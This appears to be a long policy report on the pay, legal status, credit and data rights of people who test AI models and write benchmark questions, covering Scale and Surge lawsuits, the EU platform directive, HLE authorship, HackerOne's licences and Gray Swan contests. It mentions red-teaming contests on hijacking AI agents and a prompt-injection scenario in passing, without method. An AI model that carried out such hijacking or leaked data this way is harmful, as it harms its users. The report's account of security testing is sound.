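Under Part C, Nadia, a bookkeeper who tests models in the evenings, fits the definition of a contractor less well than a security researcher with a list of clients. That does not make her an employee of every company to which she reports a flaw. The test applies to people who provide work for pay, and a company can argue that it never hired someone who reported a flaw unasked. That argument is weaker in a private programme that selects testers, assigns them a target and pays them for their time.

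Bounty platforms try to settle testers' legal status in their terms. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) defines a member as an independent third party and "NOT an employee, contractor, or agent of HackerOne". The terms apply to both bounty reporters and "pentesters", who carry out agreed security tests. By registering, members declare that they are self-employed or act for an independent business, which is close to what part C requires.

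HackerOne says that any contract is between the member and the customer whose system they test. It collects the reward as the member's agent, makes members responsible for their own tax, and bars them from holding HackerOne liable for what a customer does. The clause does not address whether a member might be the customer's employee.

Under the ABC test, a label in a contract cannot determine a tester's legal status, because the company has to prove how the work is actually done. If Nadia lived in California, ticking a box to say she was self-employed would not give her a testing business. Still, the clause fairly describes most open bounties, where HackerOne assigns no hours and nobody has to submit anything. It would be much less convincing for a tester who worked fixed shifts under a supervisor.

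### The lawsuits against Scale and Surge

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in December 2024. He called Scale's control over its workers "Orwellian". He complained about time limits and also alleged that software took regular screenshots of people's computers and that Scale moved workers to lower-paid projects without notice. King & Siegel consider parts A and B the focus of his case because Scale allegedly controlled the work and producing data was its whole business.

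Scale disputed the claims and did not admit liability, but it agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the San Francisco Superior Court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel see the payment as a sign of how hard the ABC test is for companies like Scale to pass. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The settlement creates no precedent on whether AI data workers are employees, and workers outside California get nothing from it.

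Other cases raise related problems:

- Some Outlier workers sued over being assigned to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse. Their work resembled red-teaming more closely than ordinary data labelling does.
- A woman who said she was a full-time employee alleged that Scale's software failed to count meetings and phone calls as working time, according to Gazetteer SF. Employee status gives someone a right to be paid for such hours, but they may still have to go to court to enforce it.
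- Surge AI, a smaller competitor of Scale, faces a class action from the law firm behind one of the Scale suits. Dzieza, in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, reports that it accuses Surge of tightly controlling contractors and not paying for the extensive training and tests they had to complete before joining a project.

Workers cannot count on the federal government to bring these cases. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor investigated Scale and then dropped the matter.

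### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted a directive on platform work in October 2024 and gave its 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The directive covers work done entirely online, although most of the public debate has been about drivers and couriers.

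Its main provision resembles California's ABC test but requires some evidence of control before it applies. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains.

The directive also regulates "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign tasks or make decisions about workers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about these systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Much of this protection extends to people who really are self-employed, so it could help a freelance tester whose account an automated system has closed.

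An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so testers in most member states cannot yet use the presumption against a platform. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. By the deadline the total had reached four, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

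Whether the directive covers a bounty or contest depends on how it is run. Under the directive, a "digital labour platform" organises paid work by individuals at a client's request and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. A data platform that assigns tasks and records keystrokes fits this definition well. An open bounty fits poorly because reporters decide whether, when and how to search, and an ordinary prize contest probably fits even less well. A developer that runs its own programme may also fall outside the definition, since it is the client and no platform is in between.

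National courts will have to decide borderline cases. One might be a private programme on a bounty platform that uses software to select testers, assigns each a target and expects regular reports. Calling the payment a "bounty" should not matter much if the platform in fact directs the work.

Long chains of companies are another difficulty. Germany's Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the states, has asked the government for a draft bill and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in that industry in *Employees without Employers*. AI work has similar chains. Katya answered a recruiter's advert, signed up with Mercor and worked for a client whose name she never learned. A tester in her position would have trouble knowing which company to make a claim against.

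Data-protection law already covers workers across the EU, whatever their employment status. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. They allege that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier workers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers at DiPLab, a group in Paris, found that the records could be used to replay a whole work session. If the complaints are right, Scale collected evidence that could help workers prove that the company controlled their work.

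### The case for independence

Platforms rightly argue that independence lets people work when they like, for as many clients as they like. Even AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which are highly critical of the industry, report that data workers value flexible and accessible work. Hara and colleagues note that crowdwork can help people such as those with disabilities and parents at home. A radiologist who tests a medical chatbot for two hours a month probably doesn't want a second employer.

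The Mechanical Turk records also show that much of this work is casual. The median worker logged only about six hours in total, and it would be strange to give someone like that an employment contract with a notice period. But the average was 54 hours because a minority worked far more than the rest, and a rule that suits occasional workers may be unfair to people who depend on the platform for rent.

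Employment would also have drawbacks for outsiders. Organisers that had to guarantee wages would admit fewer people and would probably prefer those with proven skills. Some would set shifts or watch testers more closely to avoid paying for idle time.

This is a good argument against treating every bounty reporter as an employee, but it is much weaker when a platform already sets the price, dictates the method and records the tester's screen. Under the ABC test, a company can still let its employees choose their own hours. And the freedom to refuse work is worth less when a tester may not get another offer, as in Katya's case.

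Organisers who want independent testers can avoid most of the conflict by paying a fixed fee for an agreed set of tests and checking the written results instead of monitoring keystrokes. Testers then choose their own hours and methods. An organiser that needs to supervise testers minute by minute should probably hire them as employees.

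## Authorship, acknowledgement and rankings as credit

Hired testers rarely get public credit, but they earn a wage. Contributors who work unpaid, or for a small chance of a prize, may receive only credit, which they can use to get a job, a promotion or better-paid testing work later.

### Six forms of credit

| Form | Most useful to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Named authorship of a paper | Academics, whose employers count publications | Journals expect authors to approve the text and answer for it |
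| Group authorship, under a shared name | Large groups of volunteers | Databases may show only the group's name |
| Acknowledgement in a paper or system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) | Specialists who want proof that they took part | It counts for little in an academic career |
| Credit in a vulnerability record, such as a CVE entry | Security researchers | Many AI flaws never get a record |
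| Leaderboard rank, often under a pseudonym | Newcomers without formal qualifications | Few people outside the field know what it means |
| Access to jobs, such as a fast-tracked interview | People who want to change careers | It is worthless to anyone who can't take the job |

Organisers benefit from naming people too, because a list of respected experts makes a test look more trustworthy. An acknowledgement can look like an endorsement. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it thanked outside testers by name in the technical report, but added that taking part did not mean they endorsed the company's plans for the model.

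### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. In autumn 2024, Scale AI, the data company behind Outlier, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, asked the public to write them. The Center for AI Safety's call, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, promised $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper. Co-authors with more accepted questions would be listed higher.

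The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the leading models of the time would get wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers, and the first public version contained 3,000, according to Scale AI. At most 550 questions could win a prize, so at least 2,450 of those 3,000 earned no money. The prize pool comes to about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. If a question took three hours to write and test, that is less than $13 an hour, not counting time spent on questions the models answered correctly.

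For most contributors, then, authorship was the main reward. One of them won $500 for 14 accepted questions, or about $36 each. On their web page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, they also celebrate an Erdős number of 3 (three steps of co-authorship from the mathematician Paul Erdős), thanks to a famous co-author. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an economist who won nothing describes being pleased to study the models' weaknesses and "get my name on an important paper".

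The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* cover entrants' obligations in much more detail than credit. Entrants had to be over 18, own the copyright in their questions, and confirm that they were not breaking an agreement with an employer. The judges' decisions were final. The terms never mention co-authorship, which the organisers offered only in the call for questions. The organisers kept that promise to very many people, but a contributor left off the author list would have had a stronger case if the terms had also included it.

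### What a place among 1,000 authors is worth

The preprint by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the organisers first and then every contributor by name. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. This version has the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the "HLE Contributors Consortium" in its byline, and the individual names come at the end. The preprint includes some people who are missing from *Nature*'s list.

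A contributor can truthfully claim to be a consortium author of a *Nature* paper, but someone who looks the paper up may not find their name. The record at Oxford's Big Data Institute for *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists the three groups and no individuals. Even the preprint may count for less than an ordinary paper. The Leibniz IPN, a German education research institute, files *Humanities Last Exam (HLE)* under "Other contribution" and lists its researcher as a "Dataset Contributor".

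These are only two institutions, and others may be more generous. Queen Mary University of London publicised the success of its two prizewinners, Søren Riis and Marc Roth, but winning the competition distinguishes a person more than being one of roughly 1,000 co-authors.

### Approval and accountability

The most widely used authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. An author has to meet all four of its conditions:

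- make a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
- help to draft the text or revise it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates any doubts about it.

Someone who contributes only a brilliant test question meets just the first condition. *Nature*'s policy is easier to satisfy because it does not require every author to help with the writing. Every author is still expected to approve the submitted version and take responsibility for their own part.

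Probably not every HLE contributor did so. A transport engineer who had two questions accepted in 2025 describes the experience in *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature. An Unexpected Consortium Authorship*. The engineer did not know that the organisers were planning a paper, and learned from an email in early 2026 that it was already in *Nature* and listed the engineer as an author. The call for questions had closed in November 2024, so the engineer's questions were probably among the late contributions that the organisers invited after the first release, which would explain why the engineer missed the original offer of co-authorship.

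The engineer was delighted. But the call had described co-authorship as "optional", and contributors can't decline it if they don't know about it. Another contributor might have objected to the paper's claims, or to appearing publicly alongside Scale AI. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem was, and an earlier message may not have arrived. An organiser could avoid the problem by requiring a reply before adding anyone's name.

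The accountability rule also matters because HLE contained many doubtful answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers then had several experts review a biology, chemistry and health subset, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The *Nature* paper estimates 15.4% for the whole public set.

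The organisers' defence is partly convincing. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, so an outsider may find nothing in the literature to support a correct answer. However, the organisers had not expected reviewers to check each solution fully, which was risky given the rules for earning credit.

A question qualified only if the models failed it, and a model "fails" whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose people write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The 95 sound questions that stump the models go through, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions made up 5% of the original set, but they are now about a third of what is left. (These figures are invented, but the effect is real for any test that keeps only what models get wrong.)

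Contributors also moved up the author list by having more questions accepted, and the Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* still ranks people by that number. This gives a careful writer no advantage over a hasty one whose flawed questions are accepted. Organisers could decide the author order after the error checks and count only the questions that pass.

Contributors did have some responsibility for their own questions. They had to give their name and affiliation, and the organisers consulted them when an auditor found a possible error. This seems a sensible level of accountability for such a large project, since nobody can expect a transport engineer to vouch for the chemistry questions. The organisers also ran a bounty for errors and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the dataset that they will update regularly. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and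 colleagues (2026) independently checked and revised the questions, and all 36 people on their team at Alibaba are named as authors.

### Group authorship in citizen science

Citizen science projects had to deal with huge numbers of contributors long before AI contests did. In the online game Foldit, players compete to fold proteins into their most likely shapes. When its creators published their results in *Nature* in 2010, the last author listed was "Foldit players", a group of more than 57,000 people. A paper the following year reported the structure of a protein from a monkey virus. Its list of authors included the two teams of players that had worked out the structure, the Foldit Contenders Group and the Foldit Void Crushers Group, rather than all Foldit players.

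Galaxy Zoo, which asks volunteers to classify galaxies in photographs, credited individual discoveries and routine work differently. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a strange glowing cloud in one of the pictures. Astronomers named it Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object") and made her an author of their 2009 paper about it. The project credited its more than 100,000 volunteers for their classifications by thanking them in the acknowledgements of its papers and listing them on a web page.

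The biologist Georgia Ward-Fear and three colleagues made the general case for group authorship in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* in 2020. They objected that the usual authorship rules shut out citizen scientists who are essential to a study but take no part in writing it up. They proposed that papers list such people as a group among their authors. Ward-Fear had done this with the Balanggarra Rangers, an Indigenous group in north-western Australia who worked with her on a study of lizards.

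The main objection is that a group cannot approve a text or answer for mistakes as a person can. Journals partly solve this by asking named individuals to take responsibility on the group's behalf. The problem is harder to solve when the members have never met. The rangers could discuss a draft, but 57,000 players or 2,000 entrants in a red-teaming contest could not. Listing "Foldit players" as an author is therefore closer to a prominent acknowledgement than to authorship as journals define it. That may be fair to the players, as long as nobody expects them to defend the paper.

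### An example with 400 entrants

Suppose 400 people enter a contest to find flaws in a model, and five organisers write a paper based on 30 entrants' findings. The organisers send those 30 a draft. Eighteen revise it, approve it and accept responsibility for it, eight agree to be named but don't want to work on the text, and four never reply. Of the other 370 entrants, 294 agree to appear in a list of participants.

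| Rule | Authors on the byline | Finders named | Other entrants named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors' rule | 5 organisers and 18 finders | 18 as authors, 8 in the acknowledgements | None |
| Authorship for every accepted finding, as in HLE's call | 5 organisers and 26 finders | 26 as authors | None |
| Group authorship for all entrants | 5 organisers and one group | 26 in a list at the end | 294 in the same list |

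The journal rule is less harsh than it may look, because the medical editors say that everyone who makes a substantial contribution should get the chance to help with the text and approve it. Organisers who never send out the draft cannot fairly say that their contributors failed to qualify. But the rule favours people with the time and confidence to revise an academic paper, probably in their second language. Nadia, the bookkeeper, might well end up among the eight.

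HLE's offer is better for her, because she would become an author for her finding alone. It does nothing for an entrant who searched for 40 hours and found no flaws. Failed attempts are evidence too, but only the third rule gives that person any credit. The third rule is the worst for the 18 who helped write the paper, since they get no more credit than someone who logged in once.

A mixture would suit most contests. The 18 would be named authors, a group name on the byline would cover everyone else, and the list at the end would record who found what. Organisers should announce the rule before the contest starts, because afterwards they will know whose names would help them most.

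### Leaderboards and job interviews

The agent challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 credited its top ten entrants on a final leaderboard, most of them under pseudonyms such as zardav, Bob1 and Strigiformes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper about the results, has 15 named authors and no group name for the entrants whose attempts it analyses. HLE's contributors wrote questions that became the dataset, so they arguably had a better claim to authorship than someone who made a few unsuccessful attempts. It is harder to see why the top entrants, with hundreds of successful attacks each, had a weaker claim than someone with one accepted HLE question.

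A job interview is a good prize for a contest because entrants have just demonstrated the skill that the job requires. It also gives a chance to people whose CVs an employer would normally reject. But the fast-tracked interviews went only to the top ten, or about one entrant in 200. Entrants' work was also less useful as a portfolio at first, because Gray Swan barred them from sharing their successful attacks until 30 days after the event.

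Between contests, Gray Swan's weekly Proving Ground gives players ten points for each success and lists their skills on a public profile. The promise that such a record leads to paid work may hold for security firms that know the site, but Gray Swan benefits when people believe it. The site also rewards players for taking part every week, which mostly reflects how much free time they have. Employers would learn more from a record of what players found and how serious it was.

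The best credit may be a visible change to the product. At DEF CON in 2024, contestants looked for flaws in a language model that were missing from its "model card", a public description of its abilities and limits. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single submission. He showed that the model would give false legal advice, and kept working on the submission when the judges asked for more evidence. He wrote for CSET that his motivation was "both monetary and interpersonal".

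The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional. Shea-Blymyer could point to that warning as his own work, and he published an article about how he won. A tester bound by a non-disclosure agreement could do neither. Shea-Blymyer also had an employer that valued the article, whereas an amateur might have gained little more than a good story.

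### When a name is a danger

Being credited by name can harm people who need a pseudonym. A tester might work for a company that forbids outside projects, or live under a government that punishes criticism of its technology. Someone who shows that a chatbot produces racist abuse may receive similar abuse from strangers. Even an ordinary author list reveals where people work and what they know, and they can't easily remove their names once other sites have copied the list.

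HLE required a contributor's name and affiliation for every question, so nobody could submit anonymously. People without an institution could appear as "Independent Researcher", and many did. Its error bounty had worse terms. Anyone who reported a mistake gave the organisers, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a permanent and irrevocable right to publish their first and last name, including on websites and social media. They did not guarantee a reward, however serious the error. A junior researcher who spotted a mistake in a senior colleague's question had a good reason not to report it.

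Organisers have good reason to collect real names, because they have to pay winners, exclude their own staff and catch people who enter twice. They can do all this without publishing the names. The statistician William Gosset published his most famous work as "Student" in 1908 because his employer, the Guinness brewery, did not want its staff to publish under their own names, and statisticians still call his test "Student's t-test". An AI tester can build a reputation under an alias in much the same way. The organiser can keep the tester's identity private and confirm it to an employer if the tester asks.

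Pseudonyms suit leaderboards better than journals, whose editors want to know who is accountable. A contributor who cannot be named could join a group author under an alias, while the organisers take responsibility for having checked the finding. Pseudonymous credit is harder to use in a job interview, because the tester eventually has to reveal their identity to the interviewer.

### Credit instead of pay

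Credit can motivate people who have no interest in a career. In one experiment on Wikipedia, symbolic awards kept volunteer editors active. An organiser could reasonably conclude that it should give more credit, but it might also decide that it can pay less, as Gillespie and colleagues say developers have done with outside experts.

HLE is a fairly mild case because it offered co-authorship in addition to a large prize pool. The $500,000 pool "seemed incredibly generous" to the economist until June 2025, when Scale AI sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.8 billion. The sale makes it difficult to argue that Scale could not have paid something for every accepted question. At $100 each, the other 2,450 questions in the first release would have cost $245,000. The sale doesn't prove that the contributors were underpaid, because Meta was buying a whole business and HLE was a small part of it.

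Credit is also worth most to people who already have an income. A professor with a salary can count a publication towards a promotion, so the university is in effect paying for the time. An independent researcher has to cover the rent first, and may never apply for a job where the publication counts. A programme that offers mainly credit will tend to attract academics and people with well-paid jobs, even if anyone can join.

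An organiser can check whether it is using credit as a substitute for pay by asking what a contributor who wanted to remain anonymous would receive. If that person would get nothing for work the organiser needed and used, the organiser should pay for it.

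## What organisers may do with submissions

An organiser can credit a contributor by name and still reuse the work in ways the contributor never expected. The submission licence mostly determines what the organiser may do. These licences rarely have an end date.

### Six uses of one report

Suppose Nadia, the bookkeeper, reports that a stranger's document can make her AI agent leak her customers' details. She expects the company to fix the flaw. The company, or the platform that runs its bounty, might also use her report in five other ways.

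| Use | Example | If Nadia later objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the flaw | Engineers repeat her test and change the agent | There is no good reason to undo the fix |
| Publishing a dataset | Researchers download her report with thousands of others | The organiser can delete its own copy but not theirs |
| Building a benchmark | Her test becomes one of 500 that each new model takes | The organiser can drop the test and recalculate the scores |
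| Training a model or filter | A filter learns to recognise documents like hers | Only retraining reliably removes her report's influence |
| Selling a security product | Other companies pay for the filter | The organiser can retrain the filter, at some cost |
| Passing it on | A government agency or another developer gets a copy | It depends on the recipient |

Most testers would probably be happy with the first use and with a warning to other developers. They may be less happy with a product that earns money for years from an evening's unpaid work. A licence normally covers all six uses in one sentence, so a contributor cannot agree to only some of them.

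### Owning a submission and licensing it

The owner of the copyright in a report can decide who may copy it, but a licence lets someone else use it without becoming the owner. Organisers' frequent reassurance that contributors keep ownership of what they send in therefore matters less than it seems.

If the licence is non-exclusive, Nadia can still publish the report herself or license it to another company, unless she has promised to keep it secret. But the licence is often also perpetual and irrevocable, so she can never end it. It is often royalty-free too, which means she can't charge the organiser for using the report. If it is sublicensable, the organiser can let other companies use the report without asking her.

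Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own both what they type and the models' answers. But they promise not to sell, license or distribute the answers, while Arena may earn money from them, including by selling them.

Copyright covers the wording of Nadia's report, but not the fact that the agent leaks data. The company could therefore fix the flaw, test for it in later models and warn its competitors without a licence from her. To restrict how the company used the idea, she would need a contract, and few bounty reporters can negotiate one.

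### The clauses side by side

Licences differ most in the purposes they allow. HackerOne's terms of March 2025 let it use contributors' material to provide and improve its services (HackerOne, 2025). The terms it introduced on 11 May 2026 allow use for "our business purposes", including developing its products. In mid-2025, entrants to Gray Swan's contests gave the company and its unnamed partners a broader licence to "use and share the submission for any purpose".

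| Terms | Who receives the licence | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, March 2025 | HackerOne | Providing and improving its services |
| | The customer that receives the report | No limit stated |
| HackerOne, May 2026 | HackerOne | Its "business purposes" |
| | The customer that receives the report | In connection with its use of HackerOne's services |
| Gray Swan, mid-2025 | Gray Swan and its partners | Any purpose |
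| Arena, early 2026 | Arena | "All legal purposes", including earning revenue |

HackerOne's new terms give the company more freedom but its customers less. In 2025 customers could use a report for any purpose, but now their use must be tied to the service they are buying. The new terms also cover more material, because the licence now begins when a contributor makes something available through the platform, rather than only when they make it available to a customer.

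HackerOne already had permission to train AI on reports before May 2026. The 2025 clause let it improve its services in line with section 3 of its separate General Terms and Conditions. That section lets HackerOne use confidential information to develop its services, for example "to train AI models", provided that nobody unauthorised sees it (HackerOne, 2024). A definition near the end of the document includes the content of submissions in confidential information. HackerOne still had these General Terms on its website in June 2026.

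A contributor in 2025 therefore had to follow a cross-reference to a second document, then look up a definition, to learn that a fairly modest clause allowed AI training.

Gray Swan's contestants also have more than one document to read. The company's general *Terms of Service* (2024) take effect when someone creates an account or starts using its services, and refer to that person as a "Customer". Because testers supply material rather than buy protection, the rules of the particular contest are more important.

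Some organisers are more protective. GitHub treats bounty reports as confidential and potentially privileged documents, but warns contributors that a court could order it to share information with a third party. The warning is useful because no organiser can promise that a government will never see a report.

### Training a model on a report or showing it one

A company that says it is "using AI on your report" might be training a model on the report or only showing it to a model as context, and the consequences are very different. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the training examples influence its later answers. When the report is only shown as context, the model uses the text to answer one request and its weights stay the same.

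HackerOne's AI system, Hai, works in the second way, according to the company's *Hai Security & Trust*. If a customer's employee asks for a summary of Nadia's report, Hai checks that the employee is allowed to see the report, then fetches it and sends it to a language model with the request. The model writes the summary and keeps nothing, but HackerOne stores the summary and a log of what happened.

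Hai can also look up how the customer handled similar reports in the past. So even though no model has trained on Nadia's old report, it could affect Hai's advice about somebody else's. Once HackerOne deletes a report from its database, Hai can no longer retrieve it, whereas deleting a report after a model has trained on it doesn't change the model.

Customers can turn Hai off for their own staff, but HackerOne still uses it to sort incoming reports. The documentation does not describe a way for contributors to turn it off.

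Some uses fall between the two. Elastic, a software company with a bounty programme on HackerOne, built an AI agent to triage reports and calibrated it against 3,300 real ones. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* gives the agent's agreement with human decisions as 85% and its cost as $2 per report. Calibration need not change a model's weights, but the reports still helped make the tool reliable. Many of them had presumably earned their senders nothing, since a triage agent needs examples of bad reports as well as good ones.

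Using rejected reports to help a filter recognise useless ones is hard to reconcile with Fairwork's rule that clients may not use work they have rejected. But it would be absurd to pay a reward for every report used this way, so telling contributors about this use seems enough.

### The dispute over HackerOne's AI agents

In January 2026, HackerOne launched a service in which AI agents look for security flaws in a customer's systems and human experts check the results. Agarwal compared the agents to "a skilled security researcher" in *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS*. Researchers on the platform asked whether the agents had been trained on their reports.

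According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, denied that the company trained generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. She also said that Hai was not meant to replace researchers. Two competitors, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, told researchers that they had similar policies.

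HackerOne later repeated the promise in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026), adding that its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, may not keep the data or train on it.

The argument started again that summer over a HackerOne advertisement. Joel Margolis, who has taken part in bounty programmes since 2017, wrote an essay on how the company had changed. According to the summary in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, HackerOne had advertised a testing product as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's earlier bounty findings. Its co-founders withdrew this only after researchers protested.

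The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* describes milder wording on another HackerOne product page, where Hai refines its testing "based on" such data. That could be true without any training. HackerOne says that its experts turned years of experience into methods and checklists, and that it did not pool confidential reports.

Nothing published so far shows that HackerOne broke its promise, and its account is technically plausible. Agarwal describes testing the agents on public benchmarks, known vulnerabilities and purpose-built faulty applications, none of which requires training on a contributor's report. But some of the company's internal tests mirror patterns from real engagements. If contributors found those patterns, their work still helped to improve the agents. A promise not to train a model doesn't rule this out, and a promise that did would be hard to keep, because employees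 cannot forget what they have read.

The promise also has gaps. It covers "confidential" data, which probably leaves out reports that have become public. HackerOne's documentation limits the promise to generative AI and large language models, and acknowledges that the company has used older kinds of machine learning for years to classify vulnerabilities. Singh and Prins seem to go further and rule out using confidential data to improve any of "our models". HackerOne promises to ask customers for permission if it ever wants to train language models on their confidential data, but it doesn't promise to ask the researchers.

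The contract is a bigger problem because HackerOne's General Terms allow the training that its executives have ruled out. The terms are also the "entire and exclusive" agreement between the two sides, and they cap HackerOne's liability to a contributor at $1,000. A researcher who relied on a promise in a blog post might find it difficult to enforce.

HackerOne also has a strong commercial reason to change its mind. According to tl;dr sec, it would be "illogical" for bounty platforms not to build testing agents from data that nobody else has, since software is more profitable and easier to control than independent researchers. HackerOne could easily reassure people by replacing the words about training AI models in its General Terms with its promise.

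### From Gray Swan's contests to agencies and customers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, helped to analyse a Gray Swan contest on hijacking AI agents. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI announced that it would receive data from the contest, including the attack strategies entrants submitted. It plans to use this material to advise on future contests and improve its own security measurements.

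Many entrants would probably approve of this. It has a public purpose, and CAISI explained what it would do with the data. But an entrant who did not want to help the US government would have had to work out that "partners" could include a government agency.

Gray Swan also sells security products. On its website in November 2026, it advertised Cygnal, a filter "trained on the attacks that reliably work against the latest frontier models". A second product, Shade, automatically attacks customers' systems to find their weaknesses. The company told customers that more than 23,000 researchers had discovered the attacks it uses in its tests, and that red-teamers had made over three million attempts. It did not say which attacks it had used to train Cygnal, but contest entries are the obvious source.

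The 2025 agent challenge could account for up to 60% of the three million attempts, and its prizes came to about ten cents per attempt. That rate doesn't prove that Gray Swan underpaid for the data, because most attempts failed and the company had to build the platform, find sponsors and turn raw chats into a working filter. Cygnal also protects people who use AI, which is presumably what many testers hoped their work would do.

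Secrecy is harder to defend as a benefit to the public. Gray Swan advertises that most of its attacks "haven't been published yet". Some secrecy is sensible while an attack still works, but secrecy also gives customers a reason to buy. A small developer that can't afford the product may remain exposed to a flaw that a volunteer found months ago.

### Arena's votes

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its rankings come from the votes of ordinary users, who are not usually looking for safety flaws. Their questions and choices are still test material, and AI companies pay Arena for evaluations. Arena's annualised revenue from these evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

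In October, investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In January, it had been valued at $1.7 billion and had annualised revenue of $30 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). With the October announcement, Arena released an Alignment Index to measure how AI can depart from human values in real use.

Arena at least discloses in its terms that it may "derive revenue" from users' content. Model providers may use that content to improve their own products, and they may not have to keep it confidential. If Arena credits a user in a publication, it may use an anonymous identifier, so voters can't build a reputation from their votes either.

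The valuation is a poor measure of what Arena owes its users. Investors are paying for future profits, which also depend on the staff, the software and the reputation of the rankings. A single vote takes little time, and the voter gets to use two models in return, so the comparison with a bounty reporter who works for 20 hours is weak. Someone who regularly writes difficult test questions for Arena has a better claim, but the same terms apply to their questions as to a casual user's.

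### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Contributors can also object to who uses their work, even if they have been paid for it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped create. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the work. It later emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

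Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Its contract prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. Carina Hong, then a PhD student at Stanford, spoke to six mathematicians who had made significant contributions. None of them had known that OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked, and most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

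Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted in January 2025 that this was a mistake. He thought Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train models on the problems.

Epoch then said publicly that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models more independently. It also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding, access and intended uses from the start.

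A promise not to train on test questions is valuable, but access can help a developer in other ways. Staff could use the questions to choose between two versions of a model, or to decide which kinds of mathematics to work on. Even if OpenAI did neither, a mathematician who works with one of its competitors might have wanted to know that OpenAI had access.

### The protest at iNaturalist

iNaturalist, a non-profit, runs a website where volunteers share photographs of wild plants and animals and help one another to identify them. In June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to develop a generative AI tool that would explain how to tell species apart. Many volunteers objected, and some deleted their accounts. They worried about wrong answers and the environmental cost of AI, and about a technology company benefiting from knowledge they had given for free.

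iNaturalist replied that it would build the tool itself and that Google would get no special access to its data. In that respect, the volunteers had less to fear than FrontierMath's contributors, whose work really had gone to a company they did not know about.

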